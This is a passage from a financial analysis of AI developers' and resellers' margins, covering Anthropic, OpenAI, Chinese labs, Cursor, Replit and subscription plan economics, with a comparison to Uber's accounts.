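The $2.51 doesn't show that Anthropic was losing money on each request in early 2025. A developer with a healthy gross margin would have a similar ratio if it had few customers and was training a much larger model.

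The 2026 figures are more informative because they put a lower limit on the margin. In the second quarter, all of Anthropic's computing, including training, cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so serving customers can't have cost more than that. This left at least 52 cents before other costs such as payment processing and customer support.

### What the 85% margin measures

Before the filing, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described gross margin as the number that most separates optimistic and pessimistic views of every AI lab. Anthropic's margin soon appeared in headlines, such as Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

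The 85% gross margin is calculated by deducting only Anthropic's cost of revenue, which was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and excludes training. Total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, so at least $6.5 billion went to training, research and other work that Anthropic doesn't count as cost of revenue.

*SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* ("SemiAnalysis reads Anthropic's prospectus"), by 许, reports a discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, its compute margin at 41% and its incremental gross margin at nearly 90%. The compute margin seems to subtract training costs too, since it is close to the share of revenue Anthropic had left after paying for all of its computing. The incremental margin means each extra dollar of revenue added about 10 cents to cost of revenue.

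The 85% also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between serving customers and research, since both can use the same chips. If half of the $8.9 billion had gone on serving, the gross margin would have been 73%, close to the roughly 75% that Anthropic has told partners it makes on existing models, according to Parekh. If all of it had gone on serving, the margin would have been 45%. PitchBook's earlier estimate was 44%, so PitchBook may have treated all computing as a cost of serving.

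The choice matters to investors. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin were below 35%. Anthropic's margin was above that threshold in the first half of 2026 however its computing costs are divided, as long as its other costs of revenue were modest.

### Expensive capacity in the third quarter

Anthropic's compute expense rose by 77% in the third quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. About half of that compute expense, $5 billion, was spent under short-term commitments.

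But the gross margin hardly changed. Cost of revenue was $2.4 billion for the first half of the year and $4.8 billion for the first nine months, so it was about $2.4 billion for the third quarter. Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, which gives a gross margin of about 86%. Most of the additional computing must therefore have gone into research and development or other operating costs.

This could happen even if Anthropic bought the expensive capacity because it had more customers than expected. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity at $1 each and uses 60 for customers and 40 for research. Customers then need 90 units, so the developer moves 30 units from research to customers and buys 30 more for research at $1.50 each. The new customers have raised its total costs by $45, but it records only $30 of the increase as cost of revenue and the other $15 as research.

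Anthropic has not published enough detail to show whether it did this. If it did, the 86% would reflect the average cost of serving its customers but understate the cost of adding customers at short notice.

Anthropic put the revenue lost to price cuts at about $600 million. With that revenue added back, compute would have taken 56 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58, so price cuts explain about 2 of the 10 cents by which the ratio of compute to revenue worsened after the second quarter. Short-term capacity could explain the rest if it cost about 40% more than capacity under long-term contracts. In the passage Rijo quotes, Anthropic says only that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more".

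The change also affected how much profit came from growth. Joey Brookhart of SemiAnalysis said in the discussion that Anthropic had an incremental operating margin of 40%, level with or ahead of the large cloud companies. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion, or 39% of the extra revenue. But in the next quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and the operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. Without the $2 billion charge for matching donations, it would have improved by about $0.5 billion, less than 10% of the extra revenue.

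Sacra gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Its third-quarter figure is higher than the 11% Mowshowitz reported. The adjusted measure excludes share-based pay as well as the donation charge.

Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion in interest over the nine months, more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion. But most of the cash that earned this interest came from investors, so the interest is not evidence that Anthropic's prices cover its costs.

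### Why the figures improved

Anthropic's compute expense was $1.72 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and 57 cents a year later. We can use The Information's figure of 40% for Anthropic's 2025 gross margin to roughly divide compute expense between serving models and other computing.

| Per dollar of revenue, January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | about $0.60 | $0.14 |
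| Other compute, mainly training and research | about $1.12 | $0.42 |
| Total compute (rounded) | $1.72 | $0.57 |

On this estimate, about 60% of the improvement came from spreading training and research over more sales, and about 40% from a lower serving cost per dollar of revenue. Revenue grew thirteenfold, while serving costs tripled and other compute costs grew nearly fivefold, from about $2.9 billion to $14 billion.

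The estimate applies the margin expected for all of 2025 to the first nine months, and treats all cost of revenue as computing. The Information's figure may also split computing between customers and research differently from the prospectus. If so, part of the apparent fall in serving costs would come from this difference in accounting.

Revenue growth alone can't explain the recovery from minus 94%, so Anthropic's unit costs must have fallen or its customers must have paid more. SemiAnalysis' figures suggest that the change was large. 许 reports that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity rose from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million. If a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million a year, as Dylan Patel's figures suggest, the margin after computing costs rose from 6–38% to at least 75%.

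The SemiAnalysis analysts credit newer hardware, better software and more capable models. Jordan Nanos adds that Anthropic can use chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and that a company with good enough software benefits soonest from new hardware.

However, revenue per megawatt combines price and efficiency. It could quadruple because each chip produces four times as many tokens at the same price, or because it produces twice as many at twice the price. The gain would be easier to lose in a price war if it came partly from higher prices. We can't tell how much of Anthropic's gain came from each, because it doesn't publish its token volumes. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American oil and gas producers must report how much they produce, their average price and their average production cost. They want AI developers to report the same for tokens, using a common definition.

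The mix of customers probably also helped. Usage-based pricing, which charges heavy users for their extra tokens, brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same group of customers spent about nine times as much in a quarter as they had a year earlier. Their extra use still needs computing capacity, and in the third quarter Anthropic's compute expense rose by $4.3 billion while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Brookhart's argument that such growth goes almost entirely to profit, because it needs no additional selling, is therefore too generous.

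Anthropic also became less dependent on its biggest customers, who can usually negotiate larger discounts. According to Sacra, the five largest provided about 25% of revenue over the nine months but 21% in the third quarter.

### Sales through cloud companies and leased chips

Margins are hard to compare between developers that record sales through cloud marketplaces differently. Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold on Amazon's marketplace as revenue, according to SemiAnalysis, but a developer could instead count only its own share of that price.

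Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the request costs the developer $15 to serve. The developer has $65 left however it records the sale, but its gross margin could be any of the following:

| How the developer records the sale | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, with the fee counted as marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Own share only | $80 | $15 | 81% |
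| Full price, with the fee in cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% |

Recording the full price of marketplace sales also lowers the ratio of compute to revenue. The actual fees are unknown, but if 40% of Anthropic's sales went through marketplaces that kept a fifth of the price, counting only its own share would reduce its revenue by 8%. Compute would then have cost about 63 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, instead of 58.

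Anthropic is also changing how it pays for computing. Until recently, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic mostly bought services from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment instead, and accountants treat such leases more like an investment.

For example, a developer that pays $100 a year for a cloud service has an operating cost of $100 a year. If it instead leases the equipment for five years at the same price, and the accounting treats the lease as a purchase on credit at 8% interest, its operating cost is about $80 a year. The rest is interest, which companies subtract after calculating operating profit. A developer's gross margin and operating margin could therefore improve without the developer paying any less.

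### OpenAI's two sets of gross margins

OpenAI's audited accounts give different gross margins from the ones it reported to investors. For 2024, Zitron lists a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, a margin of 28%. The audited margin rose to 43% in 2025, while the margin reported to investors fell from 40% to 33%.

The gap exists because the measures include different costs. The table compares several measures for 2025, using Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for computing costs and the audited accounts for the other figures.

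| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion | Amount ($bn) | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Audited cost of revenue | 7.5 | 43% |
| Computing for all users | 8.8 | 33% |
| All computing, including research | 17.1 | −31% |
| All operating costs | 34.0 | −160% |

The 66% is in line with The Information's report that OpenAI's compute margin reached about 70% in October 2025.

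The cost of serving free users explains most of the gap between the reported compute margin and the 33% margin, but estimates of that cost vary. PitchBook (2026) estimates about $2.9 billion, and excluding that would raise the 33% margin only to 55%. Sevilla and colleagues estimate about $4.3 billion, which fits the reported compute margin better.

OpenAI's audited cost of revenue is lower than the estimated cost of computing for all users, so the company probably recorded some of that computing elsewhere. Sales and marketing is a likely place, because that expense rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. As a share of revenue, it rose from 30% to 44%, while every other category of operating cost fell.

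Payments to Microsoft may explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. OpenAI reportedly passed about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft. Suppose the audited cost of revenue includes that payment and the figure for investors does not:

- In 2024 the 40% margin implies serving costs of $2.2 billion. Adding $0.7 billion for Microsoft gives $2.9 billion, about $0.3 billion more than the audited figure.
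- In 2025 the 33% margin implies $8.8 billion. Adding $2.6 billion gives $11.4 billion, about $3.9 billion more than the audited figure.

If OpenAI recorded these differences as marketing, they would account for about $3.6 billion of the $4.6 billion increase in that expense. The $3.9 billion for 2025 is also close to what Sevilla and colleagues think free users cost.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft count against this explanation. Microsoft was its main supplier of computing, but OpenAI recorded only $527 million of what it paid Microsoft in 2025 as sales and marketing. Most of the free users' computing would have had to come from other suppliers. Alternatively, OpenAI may have recorded some of it as research and development. Its payments to Microsoft in that category came to $10.59 billion, more than the $8.3 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for all research computing.

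Two of OpenAI's investors were also customers. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft $303 million, together equal to about 9% of its revenue. Those payments may well have been for useful services, but sales to unconnected companies are better evidence of what customers will pay.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's operating loss fell from $1.63 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.09 in the third. We can only estimate its gross margin roughly, because these results don't include one. Sacra reports that OpenAI's inference costs were $8.4 billion in 2025 and were projected to reach $14.1 billion in 2026. Revenue was about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's revenue will be about $32.4 billion, and the projected inference costs would be 44% of that. The gross margin would then be about 56%, before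 subtracting any other costs of revenue.

That may be too high. Revenue grew quickly in the third quarter, so OpenAI may have served far more requests than it expected when it made the projection. If inference costs reached $20 billion, the margin would be 38%.

Parekh writes that OpenAI is using discounts to win customers from Anthropic at the expense of margins that are already negative. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's expectation that its computing costs would exceed its revenue in 2026. Those costs include research, so they don't show that OpenAI loses money on the discounted sales. If a request costs 35 cents to serve for each dollar of list price, a 40% discount still leaves a gross margin of 42%.

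### Z.ai and MiniMax

The two Chinese companies are much smaller, but their prospectuses give a gross margin for each line of business.

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had a gross margin of 56% in 2024 and 50% in the first half of 2025. Most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, where its margin was 59% in the first half of 2025. Its cloud service, the business most like Anthropic's sales by the token, had a margin of 3% in 2024 and minus 0.4% in the first half of 2025. The margins for that half imply that the cloud service brought in only about 15% of revenue, which is why Z.ai's overall margin could be 50% even though it earned nothing on inference it served itself.

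MiniMax's gross margin rose from minus 25% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 and 23% in the first nine months of 2025. In those nine months, the margin was 5% on its consumer applications and 69% on the platform it sells to businesses and developers, which brought in about 29% of revenue. If the platform had brought in half of revenue, the company's gross margin would have been 37%, with no change in prices or costs.

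Margins on selling model access to businesses can differ even between two companies from the same country at about the same time, as they did for Z.ai's cloud service and MiniMax's platform. MiniMax's platform also sells speech and video models, which may have faced less price competition than text models.

Evidence about companies that host open-weight models is weaker, because it comes mostly from outside estimates. The estimate for Crusoe's DeepSeek service gave a gross margin of 71% at full utilisation and 26% at 40% utilisation, which is too wide a range to show what hosts typically earn.

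### The margins compared

The audited figures in the table are from OpenAI's annual accounts and the two Hong Kong prospectuses. Anthropic's annual accounts are audited as well, but its 2026 results are not.

| Company and period | Measure | Result | Source | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Gross margin | −94% | The Information | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Gross margin, expected | about 40% | The Information | No |
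| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Gross margin | 85% | Prospectus, reported by Kahn | No |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Revenue left after all compute | 52% | Calculated from Sacra | No |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Revenue left after all compute | 42% | Calculated from Sacra | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Gross margin reported to investors | 40% | MBI Deep Dives | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Gross margin from accounts | 28% | Calculated from Zitron | Yes |
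| OpenAI, 2025 | Gross margin reported to investors | 33% | MBI Deep Dives | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Gross margin from accounts | 43% | Calculated from Zitron | Yes |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Compute margin | about 70% | The Information | No |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Operating margin | −109% | Calculated from Landymore | No |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Gross margin | 50% | Prospectus | Yes |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Gross margin, cloud service | −0.4% | Prospectus | Yes |
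| MiniMax, 2023 | Gross margin | −25% | Prospectus | Yes |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Gross margin | 23% | Prospectus | Yes |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Gross margin, consumer applications | 5% | Prospectus | Yes |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Gross margin, business platform | 69% | Prospectus | Yes |
| DeepSeek, one day in early 2025 | Gross margin if every token had been sold at R1 prices | 85% | DeepSeek | No |
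| Crusoe, DeepSeek R1 service | Gross margin at 40% utilisation | 26% | Calculated from Patel and colleagues | No |

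## Free users, flat-rate plans and companies that resell models

A developer with a gross margin of 85% can still lose money on some of its customers. Sellers have most often lost money on free users, on subscribers who use far more than their flat fee covers, and on products built with tokens bought from another company.

### How a few heavy users can sink a plan

Suppose a developer sells a plan for $200 a month, and serving tokens costs it 30% of their list price. A subscriber who uses $1,000 worth of tokens at list price costs $300 to serve, so the gross margin on that subscriber is minus 50%. But if only one subscriber in ten uses that much and the others use $100 worth, the average cost per subscriber is $57 and the plan's gross margin is about 71%.

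The developer loses money on anyone who uses more than $667 worth of usage. The more usage the allowance permits beyond that, the fewer such users the developer can afford.

| Usage of the heaviest tenth, at list price | Cost of serving each heavy user | Margin on the whole plan | Share of heavy users at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $300 | 71.5% | 63% |
| $2,500 | $750 | 49% | 24% |
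| $8,000 | $2,400 | −33.5% | 7% |

A cap on heavy use doesn't help if ordinary subscribers start using more. If the light users in the first row increase their use from $100 to $700 worth of tokens, the plan's margin falls to about minus 10%, even though nobody uses more than $1,000 worth.

Agents make this more likely. An agent that works through many steps can use a thousand times as many tokens as a single chat exchange, according to 科技刀哥's *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* ("The subscription model of OpenAI and Anthropic is exposing acute cost pressure", 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that token use has risen faster than the cost per token has fallen.

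### What SemiAnalysis measured

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis ran tests that valued full use of a $200 plan at $8,000 from Anthropic and $14,000 from OpenAI. The tests also covered cheaper plans. 科技刀哥 gives the share of each plan's allowance that a subscriber can use before the developer stops making money.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Full allowance at list price | Break-even share of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
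| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | about $2,000 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | about $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% |

The break-even shares assume that serving costs 25% of list price. On that assumption, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses a tenth of the $8,000 allowance gets $800 of usage at list price, which costs Anthropic $200 to serve. The allowances for the four cheaper plans are calculated on the same assumption. If serving costs 15% of list price instead, Anthropic breaks even on the $200 plan when a subscriber uses about 17% of the allowance.

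SemiAnalysis repeated the exercise in October with a finer method. Subscribers see only a meter showing the percentage of their five-hour or weekly allowance they have used. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, sent prompts that used mostly one type of token, such as cached input or output, and measured how far the meter moved. They found that a plan's value depends on which models and token types a subscriber uses, because the meter weights them differently from the price list.

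Parekh reports that Anthropic's $200 plan allows about $2,485 worth of Fable 5.1, its most expensive model, before the subscriber reaches a separate limit at half of the plan's allowance, and that OpenAI's $200 plan allows about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra. The gap is much larger for their mid-priced models. Measured at list price, Anthropic's plans offer about five times as much Opus 5.5 as OpenAI's plans offer of GPT-6.1 Sol.

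If serving costs 30% of list price, a subscriber who used the full Astra allowance would cost OpenAI about $870. The October amounts are well below June's, but they cover individual newer models, so the difference doesn't measure how much the developers tightened their plans.

### Why list-price value is not cost

A developer's list price includes its margin, and the developer can change that price without changing what subscribers receive. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.1 Sol and left its plans' token limits the same, the dollar value of those plans at list prices fell, but the price cut did not reduce the cost of serving the tokens.

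List prices for similar work also differ between models. In a September post on AI price cuts, Willison (2026) lists the same prices for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on fresh input and output, but cached input costs $0.25 per million tokens with Fable and $1 with Astra. An agent's request with 142,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 444 output tokens costs about 13 cents with Fable and 23 cents with Astra. A plan that provides $2,485 of Fable usage at those prices therefore allows more such requests (about 19,600) than one that provides $2,897 of Astra usage (about 12,700).

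Megalaa and colleagues call subscriptions "highly subsidized". They estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use more than 40% of its inference computing, which lowers its revenue per megawatt by about $36 million. These figures imply that a megawatt brings in about $18 million when it serves subscribers and $108 million when it serves everyone else.

But $18 million is more than the $10 million to $15 million that a megawatt of computing costs, which leaves a margin of 17% to 44%. Anthropic's accounts imply a similar margin. If subscriptions accounted for 40% of the $4.8 billion cost of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, they cost $1.9 billion to serve. That is a gross margin of 42% on their 10% share of revenue, or $3.3 billion.

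The margin may be higher, because Anthropic attributes about 21% of its revenue to subscriptions in its filing, twice the share SemiAnalysis uses. With that revenue and the same cost, the margin would be 72%. It could be lower, though, if Anthropic records some of the cost of serving subscribers outside cost of revenue. With SemiAnalysis' revenue share, subscriptions would break even if Anthropic's total inference bill were about $8.3 billion.

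So the subsidy is probably a discount from list price, and Anthropic's subscriptions as a group probably cover their serving costs. OpenAI's may not cover theirs, because its plans were more generous in June and, according to Megalaa and colleagues, subscriptions make up a larger share of its revenue.

Because chips are scarce, Anthropic has a reason to tighten its subscription plans even if they are profitable. On the figures above, each megawatt it gives to subscribers could bring in $90 million more from customers who pay by the token, if enough of them are waiting for capacity.

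### Caps, limits on agents and repricing

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate plans, as Parekh recounts. These agents can work day and night, so they bring a subscriber much closer to the plan's maximum usage than a person typing questions. A subscriber who was getting $1,000 worth of tokens for $200 now has to pay five times as much, use less or leave. If the subscriber leaves, the developer in the earlier example loses $200 of revenue but saves $300 of cost.

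Anthropic has also restricted its most expensive models. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June 2026, then charge for it by usage unless it found more capacity. Anthropic suspended the model days after launch, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, so nobody saw how subscribers would have responded. Fable 5.1 is back in the plans, but with the separate limit that SemiAnalysis found.

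OpenAI halved the tokens in its $200 plan around the end of September and added a $500 plan. Existing subscribers kept their old limits until 29 October. The $500 plan allows about 21% more Astra use than the old $200 plan did, so each token costs slightly more than twice as much for someone who uses the full allowance. A subscriber who used less than half of the old allowance pays the same as before.

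The old structure gave the largest discount to the heaviest users. Parekh writes that the $200 plan offered about twice as much Astra per dollar as the $100 plan, which offered about twice as much as the $20 plan. The $100, $200 and $500 plans now offer the same number of tokens per dollar.

The developers have gone further with business customers, charging them by the token. OpenAI switched Codex, its coding agent, from per-message to per-token pricing in April 2026. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that large companies now pay list price for both Codex and Claude Code. Palazzolo's *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* describes a venture capital fund that gave five employees usage-based Claude accounts, each of which recently cost more than $1,000 a day.

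Large customers often negotiate a discount of around 15%, but Anthropic ends it as soon as they reach the spending limit in their contract. Parekh points out that the price of each further token then rises by about 18%, since the customer pays a dollar for usage that previously cost 85 cents.

Competition has limited these changes. OpenAI often resets subscribers' usage meters early, which has helped Codex win users, and Anthropic has repeatedly withdrawn planned cuts to its allowances. When Anthropic lowered the price of Opus, it also raised the Opus limits by about 20% on Max plans and 50% on Pro, so those subscribers got more tokens for the same fee.

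### GitHub Copilot

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which charged a flat $10 a month, had lost an average of more than $20 a month per user in the first months of that year, and that some users cost as much as $80 a month. An average loss of $20 on a $10 fee is a gross margin of about minus 200%, far worse than any of the company-wide figures from later years.

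At the time, Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Models became much cheaper to run, but Copilot also gained agents that could work through a whole task, and its running costs were rising quickly again by early 2026. In June 2026, GitHub replaced its allowance of requests with credits that customers spend according to the tokens they use. The monthly fees stayed the same, and the $10 plan came with $10 of credits.

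The $200 plans, by contrast, allowed $8,000 or $14,000 worth of tokens. If a plan's allowance at list price equals its fee, even a subscriber who uses everything pays list price, so GitHub's margin on that subscriber can't fall below its ordinary margin on tokens. Unused credits raise the margin further.

### Cursor and the cost of buying from a rival

A reseller can lose money even if it charges by use, because the developer's price already includes a margin. Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, so it spent $1.23 to earn each dollar of revenue. The Information puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.7 billion by the following spring. At that margin, a company with $1 billion in annual revenue would lose $230 million a year before it pays salaries.

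According to IDC (2026), growth did not fix Cursor's margin because each additional request goes through the same expensive models. Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models behind much of Cursor's product and also sell coding agents that compete with it, which gives them influence over its costs.

Cursor's relationship with Anthropic was once more balanced. An employee quoted in 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* ("How AI coding's rising star Cursor got here") said that Cursor provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in its early days. Anthropic executives reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

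Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting on 5 January 2026 and said the company had to build its own model. The result was Composer, which started from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi model. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on version 2.5 itself.

A reseller can break even by replacing only some of the tokens it buys. Suppose its own model costs a quarter as much per task as a bought one. A company with a gross margin of minus 23% would break even after moving 25% of its usage to its own model, because its costs would fall from $1.23 to $1.00 per dollar of revenue. To reach a gross margin of 50%, it would have to move about 79%, which is much harder if customers insist on the best models for difficult work. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the model, which appears elsewhere in the accounts.

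Cursor's gross margin turned positive by the spring. 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* ("Cursor reached $60 billion but still couldn't escape the model makers' grip") credits Cursor's own models and other cost savings. Komo, a less reliable source, reports that Cursor still loses money on individual accounts but profits from business customers, who bring in about 75% of revenue. With that mix, a 20% margin on business customers would just offset a margin of minus 60% on individuals.

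Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* still gives Cursor's gross margin as about minus 20%, possibly because it uses the earlier quarter. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) says the deal will give it enough computing power to build stronger models that are cheaper to run. The deal also makes Cursor's margin harder to interpret, because SpaceX can now choose what to charge its subsidiary for computing.

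### When a startup books inference as marketing

A reseller can also raise its gross margin, without reducing its total spending, by recording part of its inference spending as marketing. The Information cites Cursor in its discussion of startups that do this. Suppose a coding tool has revenue of 100 and spends 90 on serving paying customers and 33 on trial users. Its gross margin is minus 23% if it counts all of this spending as cost of revenue, but 10% if it counts the trials as marketing.

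A company can report a higher gross margin by changing where it records inference costs, even if its losses stay the same. To judge whether a reseller's margin has really improved, we therefore need its total inference bill as well as its gross margin. If inference spending falls per dollar of revenue, the improvement is real wherever the company records that spending.

### Replit's price per step

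Replit sells an agent that builds applications from a description. The Information reported that Replit's gross margin ranged from 36% to minus 14% in 2025, as the company released an agent that worked for longer on its own. Replit had been charging 25 cents for each checkpoint, a saved step in the work, regardless of how much computing the step needed.

A price per step can have the same weakness as a flat-rate plan. At a price of 25 cents, the margin is 36% if a step costs 16 cents to serve and minus 14% if it costs 28.5 cents. A 78% rise in the average cost of a step would therefore explain the whole range, even if the number of steps and customers stayed the same.

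In mid-2025, Replit began charging by the effort each request required, so simple changes cost less than 25 cents and complex ones more. This made customers pay for the extra tokens their requests used, whereas Cursor mainly needed cheaper tokens.

### Free users and advertising

OpenAI spent about $4.3 billion serving free users in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, or $2.9 billion by PitchBook's. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that August, nearly all of them on the free plan. The average free user therefore cost roughly $4 to $6 a year.

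Serving a free user costs $6 a year, while a subscriber on a $20-a-month plan pays $240. At OpenAI's 2025 compute margin of about 66%, $158 of that is left after the cost of serving the subscriber. This would pay for about 26 free users, so the paid plans can cover the free one if about one user in 27 subscribes. Money used this way can't pay for training or staff.

A developer can also give free users a cheaper model. On Willison's price list, GPT-6 Luna costs one-hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra. If a chat message uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, $6 at list price pays for about 17,000 messages with Luna and 171 with Astra. The choice of model may therefore affect the cost of a free plan more than the number of users does.

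Advertising brings in money from free users without charging them. If each user costs $6 a year and adverts sell at a hypothetical $20 per thousand, a seller has to show each user 300 adverts a year, or about six a week, to cover the cost. A gross margin of 50% requires twice as many, before the cost of selling the adverts.

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States in early 2026, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. In March, it put the revenue at more than $100 million a year. That was about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates free users cost in 2025, or about 14 cents a year for each of 700 million users. But the test had run for only a few weeks in one country, so it is poor evidence of what advertising will eventually earn.

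Older advertising businesses earn far more per person. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia-Pacific. Even the lower figure, repeated for four quarters, would be more than three times a $6 serving cost. But Facebook can show many adverts to someone who scrolls for an hour, at little extra cost. An hour of chatbot use costs much more to serve, and too many adverts could make people trust the chatbot's answers less.

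### Which remedies raised prices and which cut costs

Most of the changes to flat-rate plans raised the effective price for heavy users while leaving the advertised fee alone.

| Remedy | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller allowance for the same fee | OpenAI's $200 plan | Higher effective price |
| Limits on third-party agents | Anthropic's subscriptions | Higher effective price |
| Charging by tokens or effort | Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit | Higher price for demanding work, sometimes lower for simple work |
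| Ending discounts at a spending limit | Anthropic's business contracts | Higher effective price |
| Replacing bought models | Cursor's Composer | Lower cost |
| Using cheaper models for free users | GPT-6 Luna's price compared with Astra's | Lower cost |
| Advertising | ChatGPT's free plan | New revenue from advertisers |

These price increases partly support the prediction that cheap AI would become more expensive. But developers raised prices while several strong rivals were still competing with them, whereas a company that recoups its losses by outlasting competitors raises prices after they have gone. Scarce capacity also gave developers a reason to raise prices, even on plans that covered their costs.

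Usage-based pricing also passes later price cuts on to the customer. A subscriber who used $1,000 worth of tokens on a $200 plan pays $1,000 for the same usage after switching. If the list price halves, that usage costs $500, which is still two and a half times the old fee.

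## How Uber lost money and then made it

Uber had operating losses of about $31 billion between 2014 and 2022, but its company-wide gross margin was positive in each of those years. Some of its regional businesses did have negative gross margins, most clearly in South-East Asia, and Uber later gave those businesses up.

### Losses and profits by year

Uber (2019) published five years of accounts in the prospectus for its stock market listing in May 2019.

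| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Cost of revenue ($bn) | Gross margin | Operating loss ($bn) | Accumulated deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 22% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2015 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 46% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 2016 | 3.85 | 2.23 | 42% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 2017 | 7.93 | 4.16 | 48% | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| 2018 | 11.27 | 5.62 | 50% | 3.0 | 7.9 |

The figures for 2014 and 2015 are unaudited and follow older revenue rules. All the columns except the accumulated deficit leave out China.

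The accumulated deficit is past net losses minus any net profits. It fell in 2018 because Uber made a net profit of about $1 billion that year, though people usually think of it as having had an unbroken run of net losses. The profit came from $3.2 billion of gains on giving up businesses abroad and a $2.0 billion rise in the value of investments such as its stake in China's Didi.

Uber's later annual reports show operating losses of $8.6 billion in 2019, $4.9 billion in 2020, $3.8 billion in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2022. By the end of 2022 its accumulated deficit was $32.8 billion. The 2019 figure overstates how badly the business was doing, because Uber's listing that year triggered staff share awards that it had expected to cost about $3.5 billion. These contributed to a loss of $5.5 billion in the second quarter alone (Uber, 2019).

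Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, followed by $2.8 billion in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported a record operating profit of $1.06 billion for the third quarter of 2024. Operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

Gross bookings are the full value of rides, deliveries and freight, before Uber subtracts discounts or pays drivers and restaurants. An operating profit of $1.4 billion on $59.8 billion of bookings is 2.3 cents per dollar.

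### What Uber counts as revenue

When a rider pays $10 and the driver keeps $8, Uber usually records revenue of $2, because it regards itself as an agent connecting rider and driver. Its cost of revenue consists mainly of insurance, card fees, data centres and some payments to drivers. An AI developer records the whole price of a request as revenue and the computing as a cost.

If Uber had recorded all its bookings as revenue and drivers' pay as a cost, its gross margin would have been 8% in 2016 and 11% in 2018, instead of 42% and 50%. The margin would still have been positive because the gross profit in dollars is the same either way.

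Uber also leaves depreciation out of its cost of revenue. Including all of it would lower the gross margin to 19% in 2014 and 46% in 2018.

### How Uber booked incentives and discounts

Uber paid drivers incentives on top of their share of fares, such as bonuses for completing a certain number of trips in a week. It illustrated the accounting with two $10 trips.

| | Ordinary trip | Heavily subsidised trip |
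|---|---|---|
| Fare | $10 | $10 |
| Driver's share of the fare | $7 | $7 |
| Incentives subtracted from revenue | $1 | $3 |
| Revenue | $2 | $0 |
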